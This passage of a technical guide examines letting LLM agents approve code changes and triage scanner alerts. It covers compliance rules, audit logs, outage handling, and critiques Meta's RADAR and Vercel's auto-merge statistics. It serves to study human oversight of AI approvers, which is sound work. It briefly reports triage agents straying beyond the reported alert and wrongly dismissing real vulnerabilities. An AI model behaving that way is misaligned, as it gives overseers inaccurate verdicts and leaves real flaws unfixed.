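The author may fill one of the seats, which makes the numbers easy to misread. Two seats amount to ordinary review by one colleague. With one seat, nobody but the author has to look, and with none, a change written by a bot can merge unseen. Anthropic's documentation warns of other gaps:

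- The check doesn't block anything until the team makes it a requirement in GitHub.
- If GitHub's own rules require one approval, Claude's can be the one.
- A rule that lets Claude approve doesn't start a code review. Unless the policy makes approval depend on a passed review, Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed.

A policy can't use CI results either, so the team has to require passing tests separately.

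ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports that Anthropic told customers the tool may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities. Anthropic recommends that most customers start in observe mode, which shows what the policy would decide without enforcing it. Its training material for teams is more cautious, describing a setup in which the tech lead writes the review instructions and a code owner still approves every change.

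Responsibility gets harder to assign when an agent also writes the code. GitHub doesn't count an approval from the person who asked Copilot to create the pull request, so someone else has to approve it. But Copilot can also review changes from GitHub's own coding agent, so a team that lets Copilot approve pull requests should test whether Copilot's approval would satisfy the approval requirement for those changes.

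### What outside rules require

Companies often believe that an auditor requires a second person to approve every change. The five main sets of rules differ on this:

| Rules | What they require | Must a person approve each change? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, criterion CC8.1 | The company authorises, tests, approves and documents its changes | The text doesn't specify |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | The company reviews its custom software before release, and authorised parties approve changes to production | Not for the review, but probably for the approval |
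| SLSA 1.2, source track, Level 4 | Two trusted persons agree to each change on a protected branch | Yes |
| NIST Secure Software Development Framework 1.1 | The company chooses review by people, analysis with tools, or both | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 404 | Management assesses the company's controls over financial reporting every year | Not in the text, but the company's own controls may require it |

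In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses a service company's controls. The criteria come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and don't mention peer review. However, the accountant also tests whether the company follows the controls it has described. If the company's policy requires another engineer to approve every change, accepting an agent's approval instead violates the policy until the company rewrites it.

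PCI DSS applies to companies that handle payment card data. Its requirement 6.2.3 allows manual code review, automated review or a mixture. Requirement 6.2.3.1, which people often cite as requiring review by someone other than the author, applies only if the company reviews its code manually. It also requires that the reviewers know secure coding and that management approve the code before release. Requirement 6.5.1, on changes to production, calls for documented approval by "authorized parties", a phrase that is harder to read as including a model. A company should settle with its assessor whether an agent can give this approval before relying on one.

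SLSA, a voluntary framework for protecting software from tampering, restricts agents the most. Its source track covers how an organisation manages its code, and Level 4 of that track requires review by two trusted people. The author can be one of them, but an agent can't be the other because SLSA defines a trusted person as a human and lists trusted robots as a separate role.

The framework from the American standards body NIST distinguishes instead between "code review", in which a person looks directly at the code, and "code analysis", which uses tools. It lets the organisation decide which to use. An LLM reviewer would count as code analysis under these definitions.

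Although the Sarbanes-Oxley Act doesn't mention code review, auditors of public companies examine program changes because an unnoticed edit to billing code can make the accounts wrong. Under their auditing standard, AS 2201, they check that whoever performs a control has the authority and competence to do so. They can also rely on last year's test of a fully automated control if nobody has changed the program since. The rationale is that such a control isn't subject to human lapses. This applies poorly to an LLM, which can give different answers on the same code and whose provider may update the model.

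Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* argues that compliance frameworks require a well-defined process for managing changes, not specifically manual peer review. At Vercel, a model classifies each change as low or high risk, and low-risk changes get automatic approval. The company's head of governance, risk and compliance helped design the process. Vercel argues that the new process left a better record because every change now has a written risk assessment with evidence from the code, while 52% of approvals under the old process had no documentation.

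Vercel's position fits SOC 2 and the NIST framework well. It is only partly right about PCI DSS, which requires approval by authorised parties, and it is wrong about SLSA Level 4. For financial reporting, whether it is right depends on which controls the company has told its auditor it uses. Vercel says it maintained SOC 2 compliance throughout, but it doesn't publish an auditor's view of the new process.

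The claim about better documentation also needs qualifying, because Vercel's classifier estimates how risky a change is and doesn't check whether the code is correct. A rationale such as "CSS-only theme changes" explains why no person had to review the change, but it doesn't show how the change was tested. An auditor who asks about testing will need the CI records as well.

### A log that can explain a decision

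Suppose a customer of the shop downloads someone else's orders in March, and the team traces the fault to a change that the agent approved in November. Rerunning the agent won't settle what happened, because its findings vary and the provider may have retired the model. The team needs a record from November:

| Field | What the shop should keep |
|---|---|
| Change | The exact commit the agent reviewed |
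| Guidelines and policy | The version of each one in force, and the branch it came from |
| Model | The name and version of every model that ran, including any fallback, with its settings |
| Inputs | The description and comments as they stood, and which files the agent opened or the filter left out |
| Run | Which reviewers finished, failed or timed out |
| Findings | Every finding with its severity, including those the coordinator dropped |
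| Verdict | The decision and the rule that produced it |
| Override | Who used it, when and why |
| People responsible | The author, whoever merged the change and the owner of the policy |

The record of dropped findings matters most in this case, because without it the shop would have to guess where the review failed. If a specialist reported the missing ownership check and the coordinator discarded it, the shop should change the coordinator's instructions. If no specialist reported it, the shop should look at the guideline, the context the specialist received or the choice of model.

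The code is already in version control, so the log needs only a commit identifier. It needs full copies of descriptions and comments because people can edit them later.

Commercial tools supply part of this record. In November 2026, GitHub added fields to its programming interface that identify Copilot's reviews and comments and, when available, give the review effort. The interface also shows which custom instructions and tools Copilot "reported as sources" for a comment, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026). This list is Copilot's own account, and it may omit an instruction that Copilot read but did not follow, which an investigator would want to know about.

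Logs built for monitoring are not always good enough for audits. Cloudflare's tracker records when jobs start and finish, what they found and how many tokens they used. The company designed it so that it never holds up CI, so it abandons a request after two seconds and discards pending requests when more than 50 pile up. Losing a few records does no harm to a cost chart, but a lost record might be the only account of why the agent approved a change. A system with approval rights should save the record first and post the approval only if the save succeeds.

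The log also has to distinguish approvals forced by a "break glass" comment from those given because the change passed the agents' review. After such a comment, GitLab shows an approval from the system even if the agents found a critical flaw or never ran.

A model can't be held accountable for an incident, so the log must include the names of the people who are. The Claude Code team tries to minimise the time people spend on review without increasing reverts or incidents, but it still has the principle "You land it, you own it" (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). An author who merges her own change can reasonably be held responsible for its defects. She has less control over a rule that let the change through without review, so the policy's owner should be responsible for that rule.

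### When the model is unavailable

What should happen in an outage depends on the agent's authority. If it only comments, people can carry on without it as long as they can see that no review took place. In Anthropic's Code Review, for example, a failed or timed-out run never blocks a merge, and the check's title shows that an error occurred. The run doesn't restart automatically, so someone has to request another. Reviews also stop when the organisation reaches its monthly spending limit. Copilot retries a failed review once and can switch to another model.

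A team that blocks merges on the findings has to be more careful about failed runs. Anthropic publishes the number of findings at each severity so a team's own CI can read it. A failed run posts no findings and has the same neutral result as a clean run. If the team's script treats a missing count as zero, every change will pass during an outage. The script should stop the merge when it finds no count, and a named person should be able to override the block.

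An agent that approves changes should withhold approval when it fails. At Vercel, if the model fails or returns invalid output, the change goes to a human reviewer. Vercel calls this "fail-open", although engineers more often use that term for a system that lets things through when it breaks. An agent should also withhold approval after a partial failure, such as a timeout in the security specialist or a switch to an untested fallback model, though it can still post comments.

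Vercel's repository gets over 400 pull requests a week, and the agent merges 58% of them. During an outage, human reviewers would have about 46 more to review each working day (400 × 0.58 ÷ 5). A team in that position needs to decide in advance who will review them, which changes can wait, and who may approve an urgent repair.

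## Merging low-risk changes without a human reviewer

Vercel and Meta both merge some changes that no colleague of the author has read. Each company uses a filter to pick out these routine changes and leaves the rest to human reviewers. Meta has also run live experiments on recommending reviewers for the riskiest changes, described in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026). Both companies report very few reverts among the changes that skipped review. A good filter would keep reverts low whether or not human review had been catching anything, so the design of the filter matters as much as the revert figures.

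### How a change passes through RADAR

Meta's system is RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). Adams and colleagues describe it as a funnel with several stages, where a change that fails any stage goes to a human reviewer.

RADAR first works out who or what wrote the change. At Meta the author is often a program. A codemod makes the same kind of edit all over a codebase, such as renaming a function wherever it occurs. Some codemods follow fixed rules, and others have an LLM write each edit. Meta also has a coding agent called RACER that works from runbooks, which are stored prompts for one kind of job, such as removing dead code. RACER lands about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without revisions by a person. The author determines how strict the later stages are:

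| Author | Risk threshold | Does an LLM review each change? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | None | No | Meta has vetted the codemod itself |
| Codemod that uses an LLM | Safest 20% | Yes | Meta has vetted its configuration |
| RACER runbook | Safest 20% | Yes | Clean 60-day record, daily cap |
| RACER runbook on an approved list | Safest 50% | Yes | Clean 60-day record, daily cap |
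| Person | Safest 5% | Yes | Eligible role, on-call rotation |

RADAR then applies its eligibility gates, which exclude open-source code, code that needs additional reviews and code under the Sarbanes-Oxley controls on financial reporting. A change by a person must be the latest version, and it can't be a draft or already rejected by a reviewer. The author needs an eligible job, such as software engineer or data scientist, or more than ten committed changes in the past year. Engineering interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days.

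A RACER runbook can merge changes without a human reviewer only if, over the previous 60 days, it caused no production incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by human reviewers, and landed a minimum number of changes. Meta doesn't publish that minimum, which matters because a short clean record can be luck. A runbook that causes one incident per 1,000 changes has a 74% chance of landing 300 changes without an incident (0.999³⁰⁰). Meta also keeps a list of permanently blocked runbooks and bars any runbook with a word such as "test" in its name, to prevent unsupervised edits to the test infrastructure.

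Fixed heuristics then check for simple patterns, such as a forbidden phrase in the code or a blocklisted file name. After that, a machine-learned Diff Risk Score ranks the change against others, and only changes below the threshold in the table continue.

The review agent reads the code itself and sorts every edit into safe categories, such as dead code removal, formatting and added tests. It also looks for risk signals, such as a logic error, a security vulnerability or a large structural change. To accept the change, the agent must find no risk signal and report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Adams and colleagues don't report how often the agent is right when it gives an 8, so the threshold can't be read as an 80% chance of being correct.

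The paper lists deterministic validation as the last stage before landing. It doesn't describe that stage in detail, beyond requiring CI results to be in an allowed state.

Automated changes then land after a delay, during which a person can reject them. For changes written by people, RADAR has two levels of permission. The first lets the author land the change at once and have a colleague review it afterwards. The second requires no later review, but has stricter criteria, which the paper doesn't specify.

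The invented shop's order download would probably fail the risk-score check, since a new query on customer data is unlikely to rank among the safest 5% of changes. If it passed, the review agent could still stop it, because SQL injection is one of the agent's risk signals.

Each organisation within Meta sets its own thresholds, and one has relaxed its score threshold for automated changes so far that it relies on the review agent alone.

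### The Diff Risk Score

The Diff Risk Score predicts how likely a change is to cause a production incident. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version, a logistic regression with about a dozen inputs, including the number of files in the change, the author's experience with those files and whether earlier changes to them had caused incidents. This model didn't take the code itself as input, so it might flag an edit that only added a comment to a file with a history of incidents.

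The researchers then trained LLMs on past changes that had or hadn't caused incidents. The best was a fairly small model that had also seen many historical diffs. They compared the models by asking what share of past incidents each would have caught if Meta had held back the changes it ranked as riskiest:

| Changes held back | Incidents caught by the regression | Incidents caught by the best LLM | Incidents the LLM would let through |
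|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 73.8% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42.4% | 57.6% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 88.8% | 11.2% |

(The last two columns are calculated, because the paper gives the LLM's results as multiples of the regression's.) The score has since improved, to 60% at the 10% setting in Meta's more recent example. But at a 50% threshold in the old figures, the safest half of all changes still contained about one in nine of the incidents.

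Meta built the score for code freezes, periods such as the week of Black Friday when teams stop most changes from landing. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus and Abreu, 2025) reports that the model held back only 16% of changes in the winter 2023 freeze. Compared with the previous year, Meta landed 42% more changes and had 52% fewer outages. Meta also says it landed over 10,000 otherwise frozen changes during a partner event in 2024 with minimal production impact. These are encouraging signs that the score can identify risky changes, although the two winters may have differed in other ways. They don't show that the changes it let through could have skipped review, because the score only decided which changes could land during a freeze, and peer review remained part of Meta's process.

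### RADAR's results

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes, up to 25,000 in a day, and landed 331,720 of them. Meta reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at one third the rate of other changes, and they caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate. Adams and colleagues publish only these ratios, not the underlying rates.

Both ratios are based on all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't land. If every revert and incident came from a change that RADAR had landed, both rates would be 1.6 times as high among landed changes (535,290 ÷ 331,720). The revert rate would then be a little over half the rate for other changes, and the incident rate about one thirtieth. Some of the changes may also be too recent for slow-developing faults to have appeared. The paper gives no dates, and at the peak rate, 535,000 reviews would take only three weeks.

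During the rollout, Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. The researchers conclude that this increased automation without making changes less safe. However, they don't give the approval rate under the old threshold, and their safety figures combine all 535,000 changes, so the paper doesn't show how the new threshold affected automation or safety.

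The paper also reports that RADAR reduces the median time from publishing a change to closing it "by over 330%" compared with human review. A time can't fall by more than 100%, so this most likely means that human-reviewed changes take 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make RADAR's median 77% shorter (1 − 1/4.3). If it means 3.3 times as long, RADAR's median is 70% shorter. Either reduction is large, but simple changes would probably close sooner under human review too. The median time that changes spend waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower.

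### How the choice of changes affects the revert rate

Meta selected RADAR's changes for low risk at almost every stage, so they should have caused fewer incidents than other changes even if people had reviewed them all. For a rough idea of how many fewer, the best version of the 2024 risk model put 88.8% of past incidents in the riskier half of changes and 11.2% in the safer half. A change in the safer half was about one eighth as likely to cause an incident as one in the riskier half, when peer review was standard for both. RADAR uses a newer score, stricter thresholds for most authors and several other filters, which could account for much of the remaining gap between one eighth and one fiftieth.

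A lower revert rate for unreviewed changes can hide the harm done by dropping review. Suppose an organisation reviews every change and reverts 0.5% of the low-risk ones and 3% of the others. It then stops reviewing low-risk changes, and their revert rate rises to 1%. The organisation could truthfully report that unreviewed changes are reverted one third as often as reviewed ones, even though dropping review doubled the revert rate of low-risk changes.

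Adams and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They note in their section on threats to validity that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, that eligibility rules changed during the rollout and that engineers sometimes fix a fault without declaring an incident. They also describe RADAR-reviewed changes as "qualitatively different from the typical human-reviewed diff".

A footnote offers more direct evidence. Experts examined every incident and apparently judged that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. But the footnote doesn't give the number of incidents or how the experts decided. It also leaves out reverts, some of which a reviewer might have prevented.

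Intercom, which makes customer-service software, reports in *AI is approving our pull requests* that it reverted 0.53% of AI-written back-end changes and 5.39% of human-written ones, and presents this as support for automated approval. But the figures compare changes by who wrote them, not by how they were approved. Agents write over 93% of Intercom's pull requests, so the few that people still write by hand may well be the hardest.

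### Vercel's three phases

Vercel tested its system in one repository, which contains its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards. Its classifier labels each change from the diff, title and description. The company introduced these labels in three phases:

1. The classifier labelled every change without affecting anything. An informational check on GitHub showed the label while the team compared it with their own assessments. They spent about three weeks revising the prompt.
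2. The agent posted each label and its reasons as a comment, with a link that engineers could use to report a mistake.
3. The agent began approving low-risk changes. Engineers could still ask for a review, and high-risk changes still needed one.

Before the experiment started, Vercel also decided to end it if the revert rate exceeded 5.1% (three times the normal 1.7%), deployment rollbacks exceeded 7.2 a week, or the team turned against the system.

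Average merge time in the repository fell from 29 hours to 10.9, and rollbacks fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week. None of the rollbacks came from an automatically approved change. The only rollback that involved an incident came from a redirect change that the classifier had labelled high risk and a person had approved.

Setting limits in advance was good practice, since a team enjoying faster merges may make excuses for a bad month. But Vercel set its revert limit too high. The 1.7% baseline covers all changes, including risky ones, while the company reverted only 0.39% of the low-risk changes that people reviewed. Reverts among unreviewed changes could have risen to 3.9%, ten times that rate, without reaching the limit. Vercel also mentions a 1% safety threshold in its results, which is much more useful.

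### No reverts in 671 changes

During the trial, Vercel merged 671 low-risk changes without review and reverted none of them. Engineers chose to have another 513 low-risk changes reviewed, and Vercel reverted two of those. The company concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference.

If the unreviewed changes had the same revert rate as the reviewed ones, Vercel would have expected about 2.6 reverts (671 × 2/513). The chance of seeing none would be about 7%, since (1 − 2/513)⁶⁷¹ ≈ 0.073. Zero reverts is a good result, but it isn't strong evidence that unreviewed changes were safer.

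Even the 7% is too low, because it treats the 0.39% as exact when it comes from only two reverts. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 0.1% to 1.4%. Given two reverts in total, both would fall in the reviewed group by chance about 19% of the time (513/1,184 × 512/1,183).

The trial also can't rule out a modest increase in reverts. Vercel gives 0.6% as the upper limit of the 95% interval for unreviewed changes, about one and a half times the rate for reviewed ones. Vercel would need about 6,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.39% to 0.78%, which would take six months at its current rate of about 230 automatic merges a week.

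The engineers also chose which changes to have reviewed, a problem that a bigger trial wouldn't fix. They may have asked for a second opinion when they were unsure, which would make the reviewed group riskier to begin with. If they asked mainly out of habit or to share knowledge, the two groups could be quite similar. Vercel says some teams prefer review for those reasons, and that 70% of the voluntary reviews produced no comments.

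### When the classifier finds nothing

Vercel's classifier must quote lines from the diff before it chooses a label, and if it finds no evidence of risk, it labels the change low risk. Vercel says it tuned the classifier to err towards unnecessary reviews rather than missed risks. This tuning probably helps when the danger is visible in the diff, such as an edit to a payment function, but it helps less when the danger comes from something the author left out. If the shop's developer forgets the ownership check, the diff has no faulty line to quote and may show only an ordinary query and a new button.

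Some risky changes do get the wrong label. The classifier marks 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high risk, so about 8 in 100 security changes get a low-risk label. Two fixed rules catch some of these. Changes to 100 or more files always count as high risk, and files with designated owners always need a human review. A team that copies the design should therefore list its sensitive paths before it relies on the classifier. (Vercel's protections against manipulated input are a separate matter.)

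RADAR's review agent must place every edit in a safe category, and anything else goes to a person. Ona, which sells software for running coding agents, instead treats a change as low risk unless it fails one of six written criteria, and automatically approves only low-risk changes. *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) lists the criteria: fewer than 1,000 changed lines, and no changes to data-exchange formats, database migrations, infrastructure, login and permission logic, or audit logging. An agent checks them because engineers who could label their own work would be tempted to call it low risk.

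Criteria like these are applied to one change at a time, so they can miss the risk of a feature that is merged in several changes. Vercel reasonably counts code behind a switched-off feature flag as low risk, because customers can't reach it. Suppose the shop's developer merges the order download behind a flag, then switches it on a week later with a one-line edit. If the filter also passes that edit, customers can use a feature whose code no colleague has read. Turning on a flag should require a review of all the code behind it.

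### Results at smaller companies

Other software companies have published similar results, mostly with short records and no comparison group:

| Company | How much the agent approves | Quality figures |
|---|---|---|
| Assembled | 43% of merges in the three weeks after launch | Reverts steady at 0.8% of changes, reported bugs down 27% a week |
| Customer.io | Over 60% of changes | No production incidents from more than 500 approved changes |
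| Intercom | 19% of changes | No reverts in a pilot of more than 100 |
| Ona | Changes that meet all six criteria, though a person still clicks "merge" | None |

No reverts in 100 changes is still compatible with a revert rate of 3.7%. The Customer.io figure in Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* rules out an incident rate much above 0.8%, which many companies would already consider high.

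Assembled, which makes customer-support software, gives the most detailed account of its rollout. In *Code review bottlenecks*, John Wang (2026) says the company first let its system approve changes that only touched tests, which was safe but covered only a handful of changes a week. Assembled then built a reviewer in which two agents from different providers examine each change and a third agent applies the approval policy. The median run takes eight minutes and an attempt costs about $3.57, compared with five cents for Vercel's classifier, which only sorts changes by risk.

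Engineers soon began adding evidence of testing and splitting large changes into smaller ones to fit the policy. Stark saw the same shift to smaller changes at Ona. Assembled wanted both effects, but the same incentive also rewards anyone who finds a gap in the policy. The company therefore tracks how many reviews each engineer requests and how many the system approves, and asks the heaviest users how they use the system.

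The first policy was also far too strict, rejecting so many changes that engineers were unlikely to keep using it. Wang warns that once engineers stop asking for reviews, the team stops learning where its policy is wrong. Assembled noticed the problem while only a small group was testing the system, because the policy's owners were reading every change and comparing their own decisions with the system's.

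### A rollout a team can copy

The shop could combine the best parts of these rollouts and add a fairer comparison than any of them had. It would also need an owner for the policy. At Ona, the head of product design and engineering must approve changes to the criteria or the prompt and any switch to another model.

In a **shadow run**, the system records which changes it would have merged, while people review everything as before without seeing its decisions. Ona spent two weeks looking for changes where the human reviewer had added nothing except approval. An organisation should also look for changes the system would have merged but a reviewer sent back for a serious reason. It should tune the prompt on one set of changes and test it on a later set, because a prompt revised to fit three weeks of changes will look better on those changes than on new ones.

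A risk model still needs a shadow run even if it scores well on past data. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a model at Prime Video that found 78.8% of the risky commits in past data, with a precision of 92.6%. About 5% of commits there cause incidents, so out of 10,000 commits, the model would miss 106 of the 500 that cause one. The researchers plan to do a shadow run during live events next.

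**Threshold.** The organisation scores its past changes for risk and counts how many incident-causing changes would have passed at each threshold. It starts with a strict threshold, such as the safest 5%, and relaxes it only after enough automatic merges to judge the result. It should change nothing else at the same time, or it won't know what caused any difference. Ona, for example, changed how it assigned reviewers in the same period, so its 74% drop in lead time has more than one possible cause.

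A daily cap on automatic merges limits the damage from an unnoticed fault. If problems usually take three days to appear, a cap of 20 merges a day lets through at most 60 changes before anyone knows. Meta's caps for its runbooks range from 10 to 2,000 changes a day, with the highest reserved for runbooks with established safety records. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports that Anthropic advises customers to start with a single repository and set monthly spending limits.

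After Vercel stopped requiring review, the busiest merging period moved from the afternoon to between 6 and 10 p.m., and weekend merges increased. Meta's risk model holds back more changes at weekends because fewer engineers are available to fix an incident. The shop could limit automatic merges to working hours at first.

Engineers read a random sample of the merged changes as carefully as if they were reviewing them before the merge. If they read 300 and find no serious problems, such problems probably affect fewer than 1% of merged changes. The company Assembled checked its automated approvals daily at first, then less often as its confidence grew.

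The company should also send a random tenth of the eligible changes to a human reviewer before they merge. Because the selection is random, comparing later reverts and incidents between the two groups would show the effect of dropping review. A small company would need a long time to collect enough cases for this comparison, but the reviewers' comments would show much sooner which problems people still catch.

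**Conditions for stopping.** The limit should come from the shop's own low-risk changes. Suppose it reverts 0.4% of them after human review and expects 250 automatic merges a month, or about one revert. It could decide to stop at four:

| True revert rate | Expected reverts in a month | Chance of four or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4%, as before | 1 | 2% |
| 1.6%, four times as high | 4 | 57% |
| 3.2%, eight times as high | 8 | 96% |

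With a limit of 5.1%, like Vercel's, the shop would carry on until it had 13 reverts in a month.

An organisation should track the number of failures as well as the rate, because the people on call have to deal with every failure even if the rate stays flat. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that the company's merges on its busiest weekdays roughly doubled with AI coding, and that incidents grew in line with the volume of changes. At Assembled, merges rose to 2.4 times their earlier level while the revert rate held steady, so the number of reverts probably rose about as much.

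Automatic merging should stop without waiting for a monthly count if an incident is traced to an automatically merged change, or if the system is found to have merged something from an excluded path. If the fault comes from a single runbook or bot, the organisation can pause only that source, as Meta does. The source then needs a new clean record under human review before its changes can merge automatically again.

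## Triaging alerts from code scanners

Static analysis scanners search the whole codebase, including code merged before the team had a review agent, so they can catch problems that earlier checks missed. They also report many problems that don't exist. Tencent runs a scanner called BkCheck on every commit. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* that over 90% of its alarms are false. Developers and reviewers there said checking one alarm takes about ten minutes. A second person rechecks any alarm that a developer marks as false.

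A model can triage an alert in seconds for a few cents. The risk is that it closes an alert about a real vulnerability and nobody looks at that alert again.

### How a scanner follows data

CodeQL, GitHub's scanner, converts code into a database and runs queries on it. A query for injection flaws has a list of sources, where outside data enters the program, and a list of sinks, which are operations that such data could make dangerous. The scanner reports any route from a source to a sink that doesn't pass through a function it recognises as making the data safe. In the invented shop, the route has four steps:

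1. The order page reads `customer_id` from the web request (the source).
2. It passes the value to a function called `export_orders`.
3. That function joins the value to the text of a database query.
4. `db.execute` runs the query (the sink).

Scanners take shortcuts because tracking every value exactly through millions of lines would be too slow. In an example from *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), a program stores user input in a table under `keyB` and a fixed, harmless text under `keyA`. It then reads `keyA` and puts the result in a system command. The program is safe, but CodeQL and another scanner, Semgrep, both report command injection because they detect user data going into the table and something coming out, but don't track the keys.

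Adding scanners doesn't solve the problem of false alarms. Xiong and Zhang ran four scanners on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java test programs of which 1,325 are safe. At least one scanner flagged 1,303 of the safe programs. Three of the scanners agreed on more than 700 of these false alarms, so agreement between scanners is weak evidence that an alert is real.

Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, looked for the causes in real Java projects. They took the ten CodeQL queries with the most false alerts and examined 50 false results from each:

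| Cause | Share of 500 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner missed a guard or constraint | 36.6% | Apache Jena checks a dataset's name against a register before deleting its files |
| Attackers have no access to the code in production | 29.4% | Apache Tika builds a query from text in an offline evaluation tool |
| The scanner misjudged who controls or sees the data | 27.6% | Only administrators can run the Apache Kylin function that copies a file |
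| The scanner missed the release of a lock | 5.0% | Apache RocketMQ releases the lock in a block that always runs |
| The sink was harmless | 1.4% | Apache NiFi writes bytes to an internal stream, not to a web page |

The shares don't reflect a typical alert queue, because one query, which flags user input in logs, produced 60% of the alerts but accounts for only a tenth of the sample. Some labels also depend on which attackers the team is worried about. A company concerned about stolen administrator accounts might keep the Kylin alert open.

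### One injection alert from report to decision

Triaging the shop's alert starts with reading the four steps and checking whether the value passes from each step to the next. The alert in Xiong and Zhang's example would fail this check.

The next task is to look for a guard. In *QASecClaw*, Ameen, Alam and Islam (2026) show two database queries that differ only in the line `userId = sanitizeAsInteger(userId)`, and treat the one with that line as a likely false positive. But a function's name is weak evidence of what it does. If the shop's order page calls `clean_id` before `export_orders`, whoever handles the alert has to open `clean_id` and check whether it rejects everything except digits or only trims spaces. They also have to find every other caller of `export_orders`, because a guard on one route doesn't protect the others.

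If there is no effective guard, the last step is to check whether an attacker can reach the code. The shop's order page requires a login, but anyone can open an account, so the login doesn't keep attackers out. An attacker would not be able to reach a script that only the shop's engineers can run, with values they type in themselves.

The decision needs a written reason that someone else can check:

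> This alert was closed as a false positive because `clean_id` in `shop/input.py` rejects anything except digits, and both callers of `export_orders` use it. It should be reopened if `clean_id`, `export_orders` or its callers change, or after six months.

If `clean_id` only trims spaces, the alert goes to the accounts team with a description of the route and the missing guard. If the evidence is inconclusive, the alert stays open.

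The verdict should also cover only the reported problem. Even if `clean_id` works perfectly, the shop's code may still lack the ownership check, and an agent that notices this should open a separate finding. Agents often let other problems affect the verdict. Xiong and Zhang found 145 safe programs that the model DeepSeek Chat judged correctly from a single prompt but called vulnerable when it worked as an agent. The agent had moved from the alert to other problems, such as error messages that reveal too much or missing cookie settings.

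### Refining the scanner's query

A team that keeps closing alerts for the same reason can change the scanner's query to exclude such alerts. Sajadi and colleagues did this for the causes they had found. One refinement drops alerts in test and example folders, and another drops a lock warning if the code releases the same lock in a block that always runs.

The refined queries removed 409 of the 500 false results (81.8%), but the researchers had designed them around those 500. The refinements removed only 15.8% of all the results from the ten queries. Some refinements list particular classes and methods that the researchers had already judged safe, so they can't help with a method nobody has examined.

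The refined queries also kept 49 of 56 known true positives (87.5%). But the 56 are routes through the code that belong to just seven vulnerabilities, and 53 of them came from the query for unsafe file paths. The query for SQL text had found neither of the two known vulnerabilities it should have covered, so the study can't show whether refining it would hide a real SQL injection. Altogether, the original queries had found seven of 81 known vulnerabilities, and no filter can recover the other 74 because they never produced alerts.

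Coding agents can help write query refinements if they have an example to follow. Sajadi and colleagues gave Codex and Claude Code 50 false alerts each and asked them to change the query so it no longer reported the alert. With a refinement from the study as a template, Codex succeeded on 28 and Claude Code on 31. Without one, each succeeded on 14 and failed on the rest mostly because their queries didn't compile.

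A refined query is a deterministic check, so it takes very little compute to run and engineers can review it like any other code. But it leaves no closed alerts to audit. A team that refines its queries should still run the original versions occasionally and read a sample of the alerts that only the originals report.

### Asking a model about each alert

Du and colleagues tested models on 433 alarms from Tencent's advertising software, of which 328 were false and 105 were real. The alarms concerned null pointers, out-of-bounds memory access and division by zero. With a basic prompt, four models removed 26% to 52% of the false alarms and kept 62% to 84% of the real bugs.

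Two methods that combine a model with static analysis did much better. LLM4SA gives the model the scanner's report and hundreds of lines of surrounding code. LLM4PFA extracts the conditions that must hold for the program to follow the reported path, and has the model check whether they can all be true at once. For example, a division-by-zero alarm is false if the function always returns before the division when the divisor is zero.

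LLM4PFA removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, depending on the model, but it also dismissed real bugs. With GPT-4o it removed 98% and dismissed about 26 of the 105 real bugs, and with Claude Opus 4 it removed 94% and dismissed about 13. Du and colleagues say that companies expect such a filter to keep at least 90% of real bugs, which no version of LLM4PFA did. They suggest using it to replace one of Tencent's two rounds of human checking. Its explanations cut checking time from about ten minutes to three, so they could also save time in the remaining round.

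Overall accuracy is a poor way to compare filters for scanner alerts. LineVul, an older trained model, classified all 433 alarms as false and was still right 76% of the time.

### Letting an agent explore the repository

An agent can open the file that defines `clean_id`, and in some tests this kind of access greatly improves triage. Xiong and Zhang sampled 50 CodeQL alerts from five C and C++ projects, using code newer than Claude Sonnet 4's training data. The model identified 8 of the 22 false alerts from a single prompt. When it ran in SWE-agent, a framework that lets a model search and read a repository, it identified 21 and wrongly dismissed one of the 28 real alerts.

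The researchers then removed the agent's abilities one at a time. When it couldn't open other files, its accuracy fell from 96% to 44%, largely because it could no longer reach a verdict. When they gave the model the same files the agent had opened, but in a single prompt, it again found only 8 of the 22. The advantage therefore came from working through the evidence step by step.

On the OWASP Benchmark, the same agent and model cut the share of safe programs flagged from 98.3% to 6.3%. It also dismissed 314 of the 1,411 vulnerable programs it judged (22%), and the type of flaw made an enormous difference:

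| Type of flaw | Share of real cases dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Missing security setting on a cookie | 50.0% |
| Weak encryption | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 84.5% |

For an injection flaw, the agent can trace the data and check whether anything stops it. Weak hashing has no such path to trace, and the agent tended to dismiss those alerts as advice on good practice. An average rate for the whole queue would hide this difference.

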